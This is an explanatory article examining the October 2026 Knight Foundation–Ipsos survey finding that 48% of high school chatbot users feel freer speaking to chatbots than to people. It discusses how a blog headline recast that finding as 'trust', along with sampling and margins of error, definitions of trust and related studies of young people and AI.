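# Do 48% of young AI users trust AI more than people? The October 2026 survey and what it measured

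## Where does the 48% figure come from, and what does it say?

The 48% figure comes from a survey of American high school students about free speech. Among the students who used AI chatbots, 48% felt more free to speak to a chatbot than to the people in their lives. The Knight Foundation, an American charitable foundation, and the polling company Ipsos published the research on 13 October 2026. A few hours later, the blogger Ben Werdmuller (2026) introduced the word "trust" when he linked to the research and summarized it in *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*.

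A chatbot is a program that answers its user in ordinary conversation. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are well-known chatbots, and on Character.ai people talk to invented characters. These chatbots run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by processing huge amounts of it.

The Knight Foundation, named after the newspaper owners John S. and James L. Knight, funds journalism and the arts. Since 2004 it has commissioned national surveys of high school students and teachers on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech, religion, the press, assembly and petition. Kenneth Dautrich of the Stats Group conducted the eighth, *Future of the First Amendment 2022* (2022). For the 2026 study, Knight worked with Ipsos. Chatbots are a recent addition to the series, whose focus on speech probably explains why the 48% figure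 is about speaking.

The company profile in the Family Online Safety Institute's *Generative AI in Uncertain Times* (2025) describes Ipsos as the third largest market research company in the world, with more than 18,000 staff across 90 markets. One of its American tools is KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel, which is a standing pool of survey takers whom the company chose at random and invited to join. People in an opt-in panel sign themselves up, so they are probably keener on computers than people who would never join. That bias matters in a survey about chatbots, and adding more volunteers doesn't remove it, because they lean the same way. Random selection gives people a similar chance of being invited however keen they are on computers, though it doesn't make them equally likely to accept.

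Reaching teenagers takes an extra step. For Pew Research Center's (2026) survey of 1,458 teens in autumn 2025, Ipsos recruited the teens through parents who already belonged to its panel. AP-NORC (2025) combined a probability-based panel of 13- to 17-year-olds with teens from non-probability sources. Knight Foundation's *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026) reports that Ipsos used KnowledgePanel for the adult half of the Knight–Ipsos research.

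### How "more free to speak" became "trust"

Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026) is a short overview page that presents the research and links to two reports, one on high school students and one on adults aged 18 to 29. Its main point is that young people value free speech but don't always feel free to practise it. They feel least free in classrooms and workplaces, and most free in personal and private spaces, "like home and increasingly AI chatbots". The page doesn't include the 48% figure or any claim about trust.

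Knight was comparing places there. The list puts a chatbot next to home as somewhere a young person can talk, and home usually has other people in it. A student could feel quite free both with a chatbot and at home, and the overview doesn't treat the two as alternatives. The comparison with "the people in their lives" first appears with the 48% figure.

Knight last edited the overview at 14:09 universal time, and Werdmuller's post went up at 18:28. Werdmuller writes an independent, reader-supported blog on technology, democracy and society. The post was one of his "notable links" and consisted of a link, a quotation from Knight and a few paragraphs of comment. He reported that 48% of the high school respondents who used chatbots "felt more free to speak to them than the people in their lives", which he found surprising and "a bit worrying". The subtitle instead described the 48% as young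 AI users who "trust it more than the humans in their lives", and the headline omitted the percentage.

| | Text of the post | Subtitle | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | High school respondents who used chatbots | Young people who use AI | Young people |
| Share | 48% | 48% | None given |
| What they feel | More free to speak | Trust | Trust |
| Towards what | Chatbots | AI | AI |
| Compared with | People in their lives | Humans in their lives | People in their lives |

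The change from "more free to speak" to "trust" is the most misleading one. A person may talk freely to someone because nothing will come of it, without relying on them for anything. Werdmuller explained the finding in a similar way, writing that young people hold back around others because they worry about conflict and fear being judged, and that they don't expect a chatbot to judge them. A student can feel all of that and still think the chatbot gets its facts wrong. He also warned that the conversations only feel private, since the companies behind the chatbots may be able to analyse them and even use them for training. His worry that students talk freely where they perhaps shouldn't is reasonable, and it can be stated without the word "trust". When a YouGov poll of young people in Britain did ask about trust, only 6% of those who talk to chatbots trusted them more than a real person,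 according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

The 48% figure covers only high school students. The broader label probably comes from Knight's use of "young people" for both of its surveys, and from Werdmuller's post, which moves from high school students to college-aged respondents within a few lines and ends on young people in general. Readers who see the figure applied to "young people" will also think of 25-year-olds, for whom the overview gives no equivalent number. They may lean the same way, since Knight counted chatbots among the freest places "across all groups", but that doesn't establish how strongly.

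"AI" also covers much more than chatbots, including the ranking of posts in a social media feed and software that generates images or marks essays. Feeling at ease with a chatbot implies little about any of these. Ipsos' release on the adult half of the research, *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026), describes 18- to 29-year-olds as rather cautious about AI, with few in favour of unrestricted access to AI tools. That caution fits poorly with the headline but doesn't refute it, because people can trust a technology and still want limits on it, just as most people who trust cars also want speed limits.

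Werdmuller gave the narrower finding in his text and linked to Knight's page, so anyone who read the post could correct the headline. Many people who came across it probably never read that far. The subtitle is also the description in the page's code, which social networks and search engines commonly show next to a link. Someone scrolling past would have seen the headline and subtitle, which both use the word "trust", and would have had to click to see the narrower finding.

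### A share of whom?

The headline also omitted that the 48% is a share of the high school respondents who used chatbots. The figure excludes students who had never used one. Multiplying it by the proportion of students who use chatbots converts it to a share of all students.

Other surveys give a rough idea of that proportion. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teens used chatbots, a result that Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites. If Knight's students resembled Pew's teens, then:

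0.48 × 0.64 ≈ 0.31

That is about 31% of all students. The result rises to about 35% with newer Common Sense Media survey data, reported by Chatterjee (2026) in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, which found that nearly three-quarters of American children have used a chatbot by age 13. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the surveys differ in their samples and having once tried a chatbot is a looser test than using one. Still, it seems that roughly a third of high school students both use chatbots and feel more free to speak to them than to people. That is a lot of teenagers, but far fewer than most readers would infer from "Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives", which gives no number and sounds like a description of the typical young person. Even among the chatbot users, slightly less than half (48%) feel this way.

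The subtitle was better on this point because it gave a base, "young people who use AI". That base is too broad, but a careful reader would at least notice that it excludes non-users.

### What the news reported

The press doesn't seem to have repeated the trust headline. *Survey* (Palmer, 2026), published the next day by Inside Higher Ed, a news site about American universities, led with free speech in colleges. Only 37% of college students said that free speech was secure, down from 73% in 2016. Knight's overview also highlights the fall in confidence among college students. That finding comes from the adult survey, though, which had different respondents from the ones behind the 48% figure.

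The claim about trust therefore seems to come from one person's wording, so it is easier to correct than a misreading that dozens of newsrooms have copied from one another. It also means that no reporter is on record as checking the 48% against the high school report.

### The wording of the question

Neither the Knight Foundation's overview nor Werdmuller's post gives the exact question the students answered or the answer choices. The high school report is on the Knight and Ipsos websites, on separate pages from the overview and the adult report. The source used here for the 48% figure and the phrase "more free to speak" is Werdmuller's account.

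There is no particular reason to doubt the number. He specified the group it applies to, and the finding fits Knight's remark that chatbots are among the places where young people feel most free. But a paraphrase can change the meaning of a survey result, and even a small change matters for this one.

Without knowing the answer options, we can't tell what the other 52% think, and we can't assume that they all prefer people. For example, students might have been able to choose between feeling more free with chatbots, more free with people, and about equally free with both. In one invented split of 100 chatbot users, 48 chose the chatbot, 40 chose "about the same" and 12 chose people. In another, 48 chose the chatbot, 5 chose "about the same" and 47 chose people. Both splits give 48%, but few students in the first find people easier to talk to, while those in the second divide almost evenly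 between chatbots and people.

Or perhaps the students said whether they agreed with a statement, such as that they feel freer with chatbots than with people. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, so a figure from that format would probably run somewhat high. A third possibility is that the students rated how free they felt in each setting separately and the comparison came later, in the analysis, so that no student directly compared a chatbot with a person.

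"The people in their lives" is vague too. For a 16-year-old, it covers parents, a best friend, teachers and several hundred schoolmates, and the student will feel much freer with some of them than with others. A student who confides in a best friend but in nobody else at school could honestly answer either way, depending on who came to mind first.

The meaning of the result may depend most on what the students imagined speaking about. Werdmuller read it as a result about intimacy. He wrote that conversations might feel like "intimate spaces" and mentioned cases that link chatbots to self-harm and suicide. He may be right, but these students were answering a survey on free expression, and they could easily have taken speaking freely to mean airing an unpopular opinion without starting an argument. A student who tries out a view on immigration or religion with ChatGPT before risking it in class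 is doing something rather different from one who tells it about a depression that nobody at home knows of. Both would count towards the 48%, and the figure alone can't show how many there are of each.

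## How was the survey done, and what else did it find?

Knight and Ipsos surveyed high school students and young adults separately, and the 48% figure comes from the high school survey. Ipsos has published the dates, panel and sample sizes of the adult survey. Neither Knight Foundation's overview nor Werdmuller's post gives these details for the high school survey, so we can only estimate its margin of error. If 500 to 1,000 chatbot users answered the question, which is a plausible range, the margin is roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that many students who use chatbots feel this way, but not whether most do.

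### The survey of young adults

Ipsos ran the adult survey from 23 March to 7 April 2026 and reached 1,051 people aged 18 to 29 through KnowledgePanel, its randomly recruited panel. Only 391 of them were college students aged 18 to 24. Ipsos also questioned an oversample, or extra group, of 493 undergraduates at the same time, probably because 391 is a small sample for continuing the trend in student opinion that Knight has tracked since 2016.

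Ipsos gives a total of 1,100 college students, but the 391 students and the extra 493 make only 884, which leaves 216 unexplained. Ipsos also selected additional panel members aged 18 to 24 and asked panel members whether anyone else in their household was that age, so the 216 may be among the people it found that way. If some of them share a household, they add a little less information than the same number of strangers would, because people who live together tend to have similar opinions. None of this affects the 48%, because these respondents weren't in the high school survey.

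Knight has posted the full dataset of the adult survey online alongside the report, so anyone can recalculate its percentages or break them down further.

### The survey of high school students

Readers could easily link the 1,051 figure to the 48% by mistake because the two surveys came out on the same day under nearly the same title.

The previous high school survey isn't a safe guide to the sample size either. Knight Foundation's 2022 report covered 10,098 students and 672 teachers. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the students responded between November 2021 and February 2022, and that the margin of error was 1 point. But the Stats Group ran that survey, and Ipsos's surveys for Knight have been much smaller. The 2024 Ipsos survey of college students had 1,678 respondents. The 2026 high school sample could plausibly be anywhere from about a thousand students to several thousand.

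The 2022 survey also can't show whether the 48% is a rise or a fall, because its fieldwork ended nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Knight's overview describes chatbots as "increasingly" a place where young people feel free, which suggests a trend, but the 2022 survey can't be the baseline for high school students.

How Ipsos or Knight recruited the students also matters, since most of them are minors. One common method is to recruit teenagers through parents who already belong to a panel, as in the survey by Pew Research Center (2026). A parent then has to agree, and may be in the room while the teenager answers. Some teenagers would probably hesitate to report in front of a parent that they speak more freely to ChatGPT than to their family, which would push the 48% down. The other common method is to hand out questionnaires in schools. Students who answer in a classroom, among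 people they may not feel free with, are likely to think of those people when they compare a chatbot with "the people in their lives", which would push the figure up. Either effect could be small, but the margin of error doesn't include them.

### How precise is the 48%?

The margin of error covers the luck of the draw. Two random samples of students from the same population will give slightly different percentages, and the smaller the samples, the more they will differ. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is:

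margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave the answer, as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so pollsters call this a 95% confidence level.

For the 48% figure, p is 0.48 and n is the number of students who use chatbots, since only they count towards it. With 500 of them:

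1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/500) ≈ 0.044

The margin of error for the 48% figure depends on the number of chatbot users, which will be smaller than the number of students in the whole survey. With 500 chatbot users, the margin at 95% confidence is 4.4 percentage points in either direction, or a range from about 44% to 52%. With 1,000, it is 3.1 points. If Ipsos questioned 1,000 students and 64% of them used chatbots, there were 640 chatbot users and the margin is 3.9 points.

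Real surveys are a little less precise than this because of weighting. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones, so that the sample matches the population. If 400 boys and 600 girls answer a survey of students, but the student population is half boys and half girls, each boy counts as 1.25 people and each girl as about 0.83. The weighted result represents the population better, but the 1,000 responses are only as precise as about 960 unweighted ones. Pollsters weight by several characteristics at once, such as age, race, region and income, and the losses in precision add up.

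Knight's earlier work suggests how large this loss usually is. Knight Foundation (2024) reported a margin of 2.7 points for 1,678 college students, about 13% wider than the 2.4 points the simple formula gives, so the interviews gave about as much precision as 1,300 unweighted ones. The loss can be much larger. Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) has a margin of 3.9 points for 2,101 respondents, where the simple formula gives 2.1. Nearly half of those respondents were teenagers, a far larger share than in the population, so the combined results have to count each adult many times as much as each teenager. A survey of high school students alone has no such imbalance to correct, so the 2024 survey is probably the better guide.

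The table applies both versions to the 48% figure. The last column widens the simple margin by the same 13%.

| Chatbot users who answered | Simple margin of error | With weighting as in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±6.2 points | ±7.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±3.5 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. To tell 48% apart from 50%, the survey would need a margin below 2 points, which means at least 2,400 chatbot users by the simple formula and about 3,100 with weighting. Unless the sample was that large, "nearly half" and "half" describe the result equally well, and "just over half" describes it almost as well. "One in three" would be wrong at any of these sample sizes, if the sample was otherwise sound.

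Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the pollster has measured and that have reliable population figures. The census records sex, for example, but not shyness. If shy students are more likely than others both to fill in an online questionnaire and to open up to a chatbot, then the 48% is too high, however large the sample. The order of the questions can also affect the answers. A student who has just answered several questions about being judged or punished for speaking may think less warmly of human listeners than one who gets the chatbot question first.

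### What about the other 52%?

Since the other 52% may include students who feel equally free with both, the comparison of interest is between students who chose the chatbot and students who chose people. It has its own margin of error. If a is the share that chose the chatbot and b the share that chose people, the margin for the gap between them is:

1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

Werdmuller's post doesn't give the share of respondents who chose people, which is at least as important as the 48% for anyone worried about chatbots displacing people. Suppose that 1,000 chatbot users answered and 48% chose the chatbot. If 47% chose people and 5% saw no difference, the chatbot would lead by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so it would be unclear which was really ahead. If only 12% chose people and 40% saw no difference, the chatbot would lead by 36 points, with a margin of about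 4, and the lead would be clear.

### A share of all students

The estimate of about 31% of all students rests on the 64% usage figure that Hopelab cites from Pew. Pew collected it in 2025, and more recent numbers are higher. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, put the share of teens who use chatbots at four in five, which would make it:

0.48 × 0.80 ≈ 0.38

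The highest estimate comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology. The center surveyed 1,000 students in grades 9 to 12 and found that 86% had used AI during the last school year, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. Using that figure would raise the share to 41%. These students are the closest in age to Knight's, but 86% is probably too high for this purpose because "AI" includes more than chatbots.

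The estimate changes by 10 points depending on which usage figure is used, which is likely more than sampling error on the 48% would change it. Assuming 500 chatbot users and the same weighting as in 2024, the two uncertainties together give a range from a little over a quarter of all students to a little under half. About a third is still a reasonable estimate, perhaps somewhat more if Knight's students used chatbots as much as the newer surveys suggest. Knight could settle this by publishing the percentage of its students who use chatbots, since it had to separate users from non-users to calculate the 48%.

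Multiplying 64% by 48% to get 31% counts every non-user as someone who doesn't feel freer with a chatbot. That is literally true, but the 48% can't be extended to non-users, because students who find chatbots easy to talk to have more reason to use them. The 48% could even fall as chatbots spread. If use rose from 64% to 80%, and only a quarter of the new users felt freer with a chatbot than with people, the share among users would drop to about 43%, while the share among all students would rise from 31% to 35%. Writers could then report either a decline or an increase, depending on which share they used.

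### Where young people feel free

Young people feel least free in classrooms and workplaces, which Knight Foundation's overview describes as "designed for open exchange". High school students spend most of their working day in classrooms, which makes the 48% less surprising. "The people in their lives" includes everyone in the classroom, so a student who talks easily at home but keeps quiet at school could well feel freer with a chatbot than with people in general. Home ranks with chatbots among the places where young people feel freest, so most teenagers who turn to chatbots are probably not doing so because they have nobody to talk to, though some must be.

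The overview makes the claim about chatbots "across all groups", so Ipsos presumably also asked the young adults how free they feel with chatbots. It is unclear whether Ipsos also asked them to compare chatbots with people. Their answers could well differ from the high school students', since a 27-year-old has usually had more chance than a 16-year-old to choose the people around them, and may have a partner to confide in.

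### Confidence in free speech

Ipsos found that 88% of the young adults agree that protecting free speech is an important part of American democracy, a share that has hardly changed since 2021. White, Black, Hispanic and Asian American respondents broadly agree on this, as do Republicans, Democrats and independents. But only 32% of the young adults say freedom of speech is secure, and about twice as many think it is under threat. They are about as worried about freedom of the press, equal protection under the law and the right to privacy.

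College students are slightly more confident that freedom of speech is secure, at 37%, down from 73% in 2016. That 36-point fall is many times larger than any plausible margin of error. Palmer reported a similar fall for freedom of the press, which 40% of college students now consider secure, compared with 81% a decade ago. By the simple formula, the 37% would have a margin of error of about 4.8 points with only the 391 students in the main sample, but the oversample brings the total to 1,100 and reduces the margin to about 2.9 points.

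Confidence in the right to free speech has collapsed over a period in which social pressure on campus has, if anything, eased a little. This year 57% of college students thought the climate on their campus discouraged people from speaking their minds, down from 65% in 2021 and the lowest level since 2016. Ipsos also found that fewer students feel uncomfortable because of something said on campus than two years ago. These results don't fit well with explaining the 48% by saying that young people have lost the freedom to speak to each other and have turned to AI instead.

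The two trends are compatible because the questions concern different threats. The question of whether free speech is "secure" is largely about governments, courts and institutions, while the campus climate depends on the people nearby. The 48% figure also concerns the people nearby, so the fall from 73% to 37% is poor evidence about what caused that figure. John Sands, who runs Knight's work on information and society, told Palmer that even with the campus trend it is hard to know whether students are responding to a broad shift in society or a flare-up at particular colleges.

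### Why they hold back

The most common reason young adults gave for keeping an opinion to themselves was that they prefer to keep their personal views private. About one in four mentioned fear of negative consequences around classmates, professors or colleagues, such as being "canceled" (publicly shunned over something they said).

Nearly two-thirds of the young adults have never faced repercussions for expressing their views. Among those who have, the most common repercussion was being blocked or unfollowed on social media. Most young adults also believe that speech can do as much damage as physical violence, so some may also stay silent to avoid hurting others. When someone else says something inappropriate, few do more than call it out or keep their distance.

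Werdmuller instead emphasized fear of being judged. He may have drawn on the high school report, and 16-year-olds may well worry more about their classmates than 25-year-olds do about their colleagues. Among the adults, though, that fear ranks second to simply preferring privacy.

The difference affects how we should read the 48%. If students mainly fear being judged, a chatbot is attractive because no one is there to judge them. If they mainly want to keep their views private, it is attractive only as long as they believe the conversation stays private. That makes their ease more fragile, since one news story about leaked conversations could end it. The privacy explanation is also hard to reconcile with another result of the adult survey, that young adults put a high priority on the privacy of their personal data. Perhaps they worry mainly about which acquaintances might find out, and don't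 think about the company that runs the chatbot.

### Differences by race and income

Young adults of all races value free speech, but Ipsos found that Black and Hispanic young adults in particular have a hard time exercising it without consequences. In Werdmuller's summary, white and wealthier respondents feel more able to speak without consequence, while only 28% of Black respondents feel able to. He didn't say which of the two surveys the 28% comes from, so it can't safely be treated, like the 48%, as a figure for high school students. Knight Foundation reported a similar gap in high schools in 2022, when students from racial minorities, young women and non-binary students were less likely than white and male students to feel that the First Amendment protects them.

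Subgroup percentages are also much less precise than those for the whole sample. If 150 Black respondents answered the question, the 28% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points before any weighting.

Income is the only characteristic that Werdmuller connected directly to the chatbot result. He wrote that people from low-income backgrounds felt freer with chatbots "more than most", but he gave no percentage, and how much weight this deserves depends on the size of the gap. If 500 chatbot users answered and 100 of them came from low-income families, the margin of error for the difference between those 100 and the other 400 would be about 11 points, so even a 10-point gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 chatbot users split in the same proportion, the margin would still be about 8 points.

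If the gap is real, it could have several causes. Students who expect worse consequences for speaking openly have more to gain from talking to a chatbot, which can't punish them. The differences in who feels able to speak without consequences fit this explanation. But poorer students may also have less privacy at home or fewer adults with time to listen, and the income groups may differ in which students use chatbots at all. A single percentage for each group isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

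### Views on AI-generated speech

The adult survey also covered AI-generated content. Young adults don't think the First Amendment should protect it. If the law followed their view, the government could restrict text and images made by AI in ways that courts would forbid for those made by people. Few young adults support letting AI tools generate material that could be offensive or biased.

A student can feel free to speak to a chatbot and still agree with all of this, because the First Amendment question concerns the chatbot's replies, not the student's own speech. People who use chatbots for personal matters may even have more reason to want rules for those replies, since an offensive or biased answer would reach them when they are vulnerable. However, these are the opinions of 18- to 29-year-olds, and high school students, who encountered chatbots at a younger age, may see the matter differently.

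## Is feeling free to speak to a chatbot the same as trusting it?

No, a student can speak freely to a chatbot without trusting it much, or trust it a good deal without telling it anything personal. People mostly confide in those they trust, so the headline about trust isn't absurd. But the 48% figure supports at most the narrower claim that many students expect less trouble from telling a chatbot something than from telling people they know.

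### What researchers mean by trust

One of the most widely used definitions of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust in this sense requires something to be at stake.

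In their model, whether we trust someone depends partly on how readily we trust people in general and partly on three qualities we see in the other person. Ability is competence in a particular area, and it may not carry over to others, since a good analyst can be bad with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do us good, apart from any profit. Integrity is sticking to principles we find acceptable.

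A person can have some of these qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee deciding whether to admit her mistakes to a manager. A capable and honest manager with no particular attachment to her might use the information in a way that helps the company but hurts her. A kind but incompetent one might tell the wrong people and damage her career while trying to help.

In the model, trust is also distinct from acting on it. Trust is a willingness to take a risk, and people take the risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Suppose a student's trust in her mother is 8 out of 10, but she rates the risk of bringing up last night's quarrel at 9 because it could start again. She keeps quiet. Her trust in a chatbot is only 3, but she rates the risk of telling it about the quarrel at 2, so she does. Someone who judged her trust by whom she talked to would wrongly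 conclude that she trusts the chatbot more than her mother.

### Trust to do what?

Mayer and colleagues wrote that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" For chatbot users, the second question has three main answers.

Trust in accuracy means expecting what a source says to be true. It depends mostly on ability, though a knowledgeable source also has to be honest. Trust in confidentiality means expecting that the other party won't pass on what someone tells them or use it against that person. It depends mainly on integrity, which in the model includes discreetness, but ability matters too, because a well-meaning company with poor security can still leak its users' conversations. Trust in goodwill means expecting the other party to act in one's interest, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence.

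A chatbot doesn't fit their model perfectly, because they had relationships at work in mind and their definition covers only an identifiable party that seems to act of its own will. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather. Students who think of a chatbot as a tool may rely on it in much the same way. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) similarly distinguishes trust between people, which depends on assumptions about motives and goals, from trust in AI, which rests on expecting it to perform consistently. It acknowledges that people may also come to see benevolence in a chatbot that simulates a relationship. But if students judge people by their motives and chatbots by their performance, "trust AI more than people" compares two different things.

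For confidentiality, the relevant party is usually the company that runs the chatbot, which certainly does have motives.

### One student, four answers

Take a 16-year-old who has had a bad quarrel with her family. She tells a chatbot about it because a chatbot can't gossip at school. She doubts its advice, and in an emergency she would still call one of her parents. A pollster could put four different questions to her:

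| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose advice about the quarrel is more likely to be right? (accuracy) | A person's | The chatbot has only her side of the story |
| Who is less likely to spread what you say? (confidentiality) | The chatbot | Friends talk |
| Who would look after you if you were in trouble? (goodwill) | A parent | A parent would come and get her |
| With whom do you feel more free to speak? (the Knight–Ipsos question, as Werdmuller paraphrased it) | The chatbot | Nobody at school will find out |

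She counts towards the 48%, but the headline is wrong to suggest that she trusts AI more than people to be accurate or to mean her well. It is right that she trusts AI more to keep what she says private only if she is thinking of keeping it from her friends, not from the company.

A classmate might believe ChatGPT over his friends on any question about chemistry or history but never tell it anything personal, because he assumes the company keeps everything. He trusts the chatbot's accuracy more than she does, yet he could easily be among the other 52%.

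Some evidence suggests that there are real students like the girl in the example. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering problems by people and by AI, first without labels and then with labels that were sometimes swapped. They considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible than AI, but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent. They were sceptical of AI but used it constantly. One knew that AI makes mistakes but used it "way more than I probably should", because they could check things privately without being judged. Another called AI terrible at maths but still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning.

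Eight adults' comments about coursework show that this combination is possible and that people can describe it in themselves, but we can't infer from them how common it is among teenagers with family problems.

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance can operate independently, which may be a little too strong. They mostly count trust in accuracy, but students who value being able to ask in private are arguably showing trust in confidentiality. If so, they are still acting on trust when they rely on a chatbot.

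### Is the headline defensible?

There is a decent case that feeling free to speak to a chatbot amounts to trusting it. Confiding in someone is a common sign of trust, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) notes that it also helps to build trust and intimacy in human relationships. To illustrate trust in a mentor, Mayer and colleagues asked whether an employee would trust the mentor enough to "divulge sensitive information". They also recommended measuring trust by surveying people's willingness to be vulnerable. A student who feels free to tell a chatbot about her family seems willing to be vulnerable, so the Knight–Ipsos question may come closer to measuring trust than it first appears.

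The risk Werdmuller warned about is also real. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) examines people who use general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, and describes them as disclosing deeply emotional and sensitive information. Its participants often called the conversations "nonjudgmental", and it links chatbots' human-like style to both growing trust and oversharing. A wary student could also become less wary over time. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, when taking a risk turns out well, people think better of whoever they trusted, and a few hundred pleasant chats with no visible harm would probably have that effect.

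One reason to distinguish feeling free to speak from trust is that people sometimes speak freely because they see nothing at stake. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, discuss the "stranger on the train", whom people tell things they would normally keep to themselves. The passenger talks because she will never meet the stranger again, so it hardly matters what he thinks or whom he tells. She needs no reason to think him wise, discreet or fond of her. In the paper's experiment, people who discussed loneliness in their first session felt more comfortable with a chatbot that introduced itself as a forgetful stranger than with one that promised to remember them. If disclosure always came from a trusting relationship, we would expect the opposite result.

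It also matters whether students notice the risk. Mayer and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who used "confidence" for cases where people don't consider the alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. He used "trust" for choosing to go ahead despite possible disappointment. In this sense, a student who knows that the company stores her chats and decides it will probably treat them decently trusts it, while one who has never wondered where her chats go doesn't, even if she types the same words.

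Expecting a chatbot to respond without scorn is also not enough to count as trusting it. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability with the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Such a boss is perfectly predictable, but not someone to be open with. A predictably gentle chatbot is much more inviting, but a user can be sure of its tone without being willing to depend on it.

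These objections refute the headline as worded, because "trust" without qualification suggests all three kinds, and someone can speak freely to a chatbot without having any of them. A defensible headline would have been that nearly half of the high school students who use chatbots find them easier to open up to than people.

### How researchers measure trust in AI

Researchers don't agree on how to measure trust in AI. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, cites reviews that found wide variation in how studies define and measure trust. Among the students it studied, frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while those with a deeper technical understanding were more cautious. Frequent use might build trust, or people who already trust ChatGPT might use it more.

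Many researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that records of conversations show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or what they later decide. A transcript in which a teenager describes a breakup to a chatbot is therefore good evidence of disclosure but rather weak evidence of trust.

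*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared what people think of an AI advisor with whether they follow it. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an advisor, and could then change their answers. In the third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, the advisor argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions discussed. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had been very sure of.

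Among participants who had a conversation with the advisor and learned the correct answer after each question, 67% gave in to an advisor that had been right so far, and 21% to one that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. (This 48% is unrelated to Knight's.) But participants without feedback still rated the two versions differently on how deceptive they were, so they had apparently noticed something about the advisor's quality that didn't change whether they gave in.

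In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues summarize this as trusting the AI more, which sounds much like the survey's headline, but they measured reliance. The human advisors were also other participants recruited online, who often knew little about the subject. Someone could prefer a chatbot's answer about physics to a stranger's and still trust their mother more than either.

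Researchers measure disclosure separately from trust. *The Rise of AI Companions* uses a seven-item questionnaire on how comfortable people feel sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots, with each item rated from 1 to 7. It also sorts users' messages into those that reveal something sensitive, those that mention the user but reveal nothing sensitive, and those that don't mention the user. Knight's finding is closest to what the questionnaire measures, which the researchers call willingness to self-disclose.

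### Which people?

Respondents may have taken "the people in their lives" to mean classmates, parents or teachers, and students keep quiet around each for different reasons.

The main worry with a classmate is probably gossip. The girl in the example feels freer with a chatbot because it has no connection to her school, so her answer here is some evidence of whom she trusts to keep a secret. It is much weaker evidence of who she thinks cares about her, since she may be sure that her best friend does and equally sure that the friend can't keep a secret.

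A student deciding whether to confide in her parents has less reason to worry about gossip than about how they will react. They can be hurt or angry, or take away her phone, and they may be one side of the quarrel she wants to talk about. Many of these reactions come from caring about her, so her parents' goodwill may be part of why she holds back. Home ranks among the freest places to speak in Knight Foundation's overview, so this reserve may be limited to certain subjects. She might discuss politics at dinner without hesitation but tell only the chatbot about a boyfriend.

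A teacher is closer to the instructors in Pal and colleagues' study, whom students respected but avoided. A student may fully trust a teacher's knowledge and still not want to look stupid in front of someone who grades her. The law also limits confidentiality, because American teachers generally have to report suspected abuse or neglect. A student who knows this may confide in a chatbot instead because she expects the teacher to act on what she says.

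## What do other surveys find about young people's trust in AI?

Many young people trust AI to get facts right, but far fewer say they prefer it to people. In England, 47% of those aged 11 to 24 would trust AI over a human to check a fact. In another English poll, only 6% of the young people who turned to chatbots said they did so because they trusted AI more than people. These two results and the 48% figure seem to conflict only if we assume that all three measure the same thing.

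### Checking a fact

The 47% comes from a poll of more than 4,000 young people that the think tank Public First ran in August 2026. The historian and former headmaster Anthony Seldon and the venture capitalist Tim Bunting used it in *Britain's Greatest Education Opportunity Ever*, which Public First also published. They want English schools to adopt AI much faster, according to Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026). High trust among pupils suits their argument that schools have fallen behind, though that's no reason to doubt the number.

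Black Country Radio's *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking*, which carries a Sky News story, adds that young men were even more likely than young people overall to trust AI over a person. BriefTea's *47% of England's youth trust AI more than humans for facts*, a summary of a story by the radio station LBC, gives the exact overall figure. None of this coverage quotes the question, so it's unclear whether respondents could answer "both equally" or "don't know".

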